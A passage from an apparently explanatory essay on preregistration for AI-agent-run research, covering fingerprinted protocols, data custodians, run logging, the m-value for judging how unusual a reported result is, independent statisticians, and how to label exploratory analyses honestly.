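*SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that run long experiments, enforced its plan with software. Before the formal run, the researchers calculated a digital fingerprint for each of 167 code and settings files. The run would start only if every fingerprint still matched. They also fixed the analysis code before any formal score existed. However, they left the preregistration documents out of the fingerprint check and recorded those documents' fingerprints only afterwards.

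For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), researchers deposited their protocol with an outside archive. They planned not to look at any results until all 60 training runs were finished, but their software evaluated each run as soon as it was done. After outcomes were known, they corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448. They report that they did not change the scientific plan in response to the results. The archive can confirm the protocol's original text, but not whether early results influenced later decisions.

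The preregistration for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) was timestamped only in the project's own code repository. The researchers acknowledge that this is weaker than an external registry, because a repository's owners control its history. They also disclose that some groups were smaller than planned, and that they chose one statistic after seeing a result reverse, so readers can discount that statistic.

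*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project that kept a ledger of amendments to its protocol. Its software rejected some entries from the project's own coordinating role because they broke the rules. The project labelled everything before the protocol was final as exploratory. The project had no control group, so it cannot show that the procedure improved the research. In all four projects, we know about the weaknesses because the researchers reported them, and less careful teams may report fewer.

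### Keeping the data out of reach

A data custodian can prevent an agent from seeing the data before registering its plan, which a time stamp alone cannot do. The custodian releases the data only once the plan is public, much as CASP's organizers hold back protein structures. For stronger protection, the custodian can run the registered code and return only the results, so that the agent cannot explore the data. Both arrangements require a custodian whom both sides trust, and neither works for a dataset that is already public.

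When data are public, researchers can wait for new measurements. The immigration experiment used a recurring international survey, so somebody could register an analysis before the next round and apply it to the new answers. This is slow, but whoever writes the plan can't have seen those answers, because they haven't been collected yet.

Logging every run is quicker. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find flaws in AI-generated research, half of which contained the flaw in question. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted many of the flaws, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A log also covers only the runs inside the logging system,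 so it is most useful when the agent cannot get the data anywhere else.

Miao and colleagues use logged runs to judge how unusual a reported result is. They have agents with different assigned beliefs produce many analyses of the same data and discard those with major errors. If L is the share of the remaining results at or below the reported one, and U is the share at or above it, the m-value is

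m = 2 × min(L, U).

A small m-value means that few reasonable analyses give such an extreme result. One human team had reported a negative effect of immigration, more than 12 standard errors below zero. That result had a tiny p-value but an m-value of 0.03. The middle 95% of the agents' analyses ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so a researcher could have reported a significant effect in either direction. This comparison cost about $100 to produce.

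The m-value needs no preregistration and can be calculated after publication, but it depends on which analyses the agents happen to try. Many agents may repeat a common mistake, and an unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a problem correctly. So a low m-value is a reason to ask why the researchers chose that analysis, but not proof that they searched for it.

Another remedy is to have an independent statistician, who has no stake in the result and hasn't seen the data, specify the sample, the control variables and the test. Unlike ordinary preregistration, this separates the author of the specification from the system that produces the answer. It may also prevent honest mistakes. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *Fisher-R1* that AI agents frequently draw wrong conclusions from hypothesis tests because of subtle statistical errors, even when their code runs correctly. A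 statistician can make mistakes too, and registering a bad test only commits the agent to running it. The statistician's independence also offers little protection if the agent has already seen the results and helps to draft the plan.

### Changing the question midway

Many scientists object that good research often changes direction. An experiment may produce an unexpected result, or the data may show that the planned analysis makes no sense. A researcher who ignored this to follow the plan would do worse science. The objection is especially strong for AI agents, because they can explore far more possibilities than a person and would be much less useful if they could only carry out instructions.

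Supporters of preregistration reply that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results. The Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, considers both exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, and confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses fixed beforehand, important, but says that the same data cannot be used for both. Registered reports allow extra analyses in the final paper, and CONSORT allows even a change of outcome if the researchers declare it. Some evidence also suggests that fixed plans don't make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

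The reply is sound in principle, but researchers have to apply the label honestly and readers have to pay attention to it. In COMPare's trials, researchers had declared only 14% of their new outcomes as new. In AI-run studies, software can do part of this checking. The developers of the A/B testing assistant now audit its sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions added after the results, and experiments extended after someone looked at the results.

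The word "exploratory" is also too vague when analyses take little effort to run. A pattern that a researcher noticed after trying three models deserves more confidence than one that an agent picked from thousands. The label should therefore include how many analyses the agent ran and how it chose among them, which can be determined from a complete log.

A promising exploratory result can become the hypothesis of a new study. The 12 heart trials that found a benefit only on a secondary measure are reasonable candidates, since a later trial could declare that measure as its primary outcome. If the dataset is large, a custodian can save time by withholding half of it from the agent. The agent explores the first half freely, registers one hypothesis and tests it on the second half.

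Some questions, such as those about a single historical event, will never have a second dataset. Preregistration can't supply independent evidence if the researchers already know the records. The researchers can still publish every analysis they ran and show how much the conclusion depends on their choices, but the hypothesis remains exploratory.
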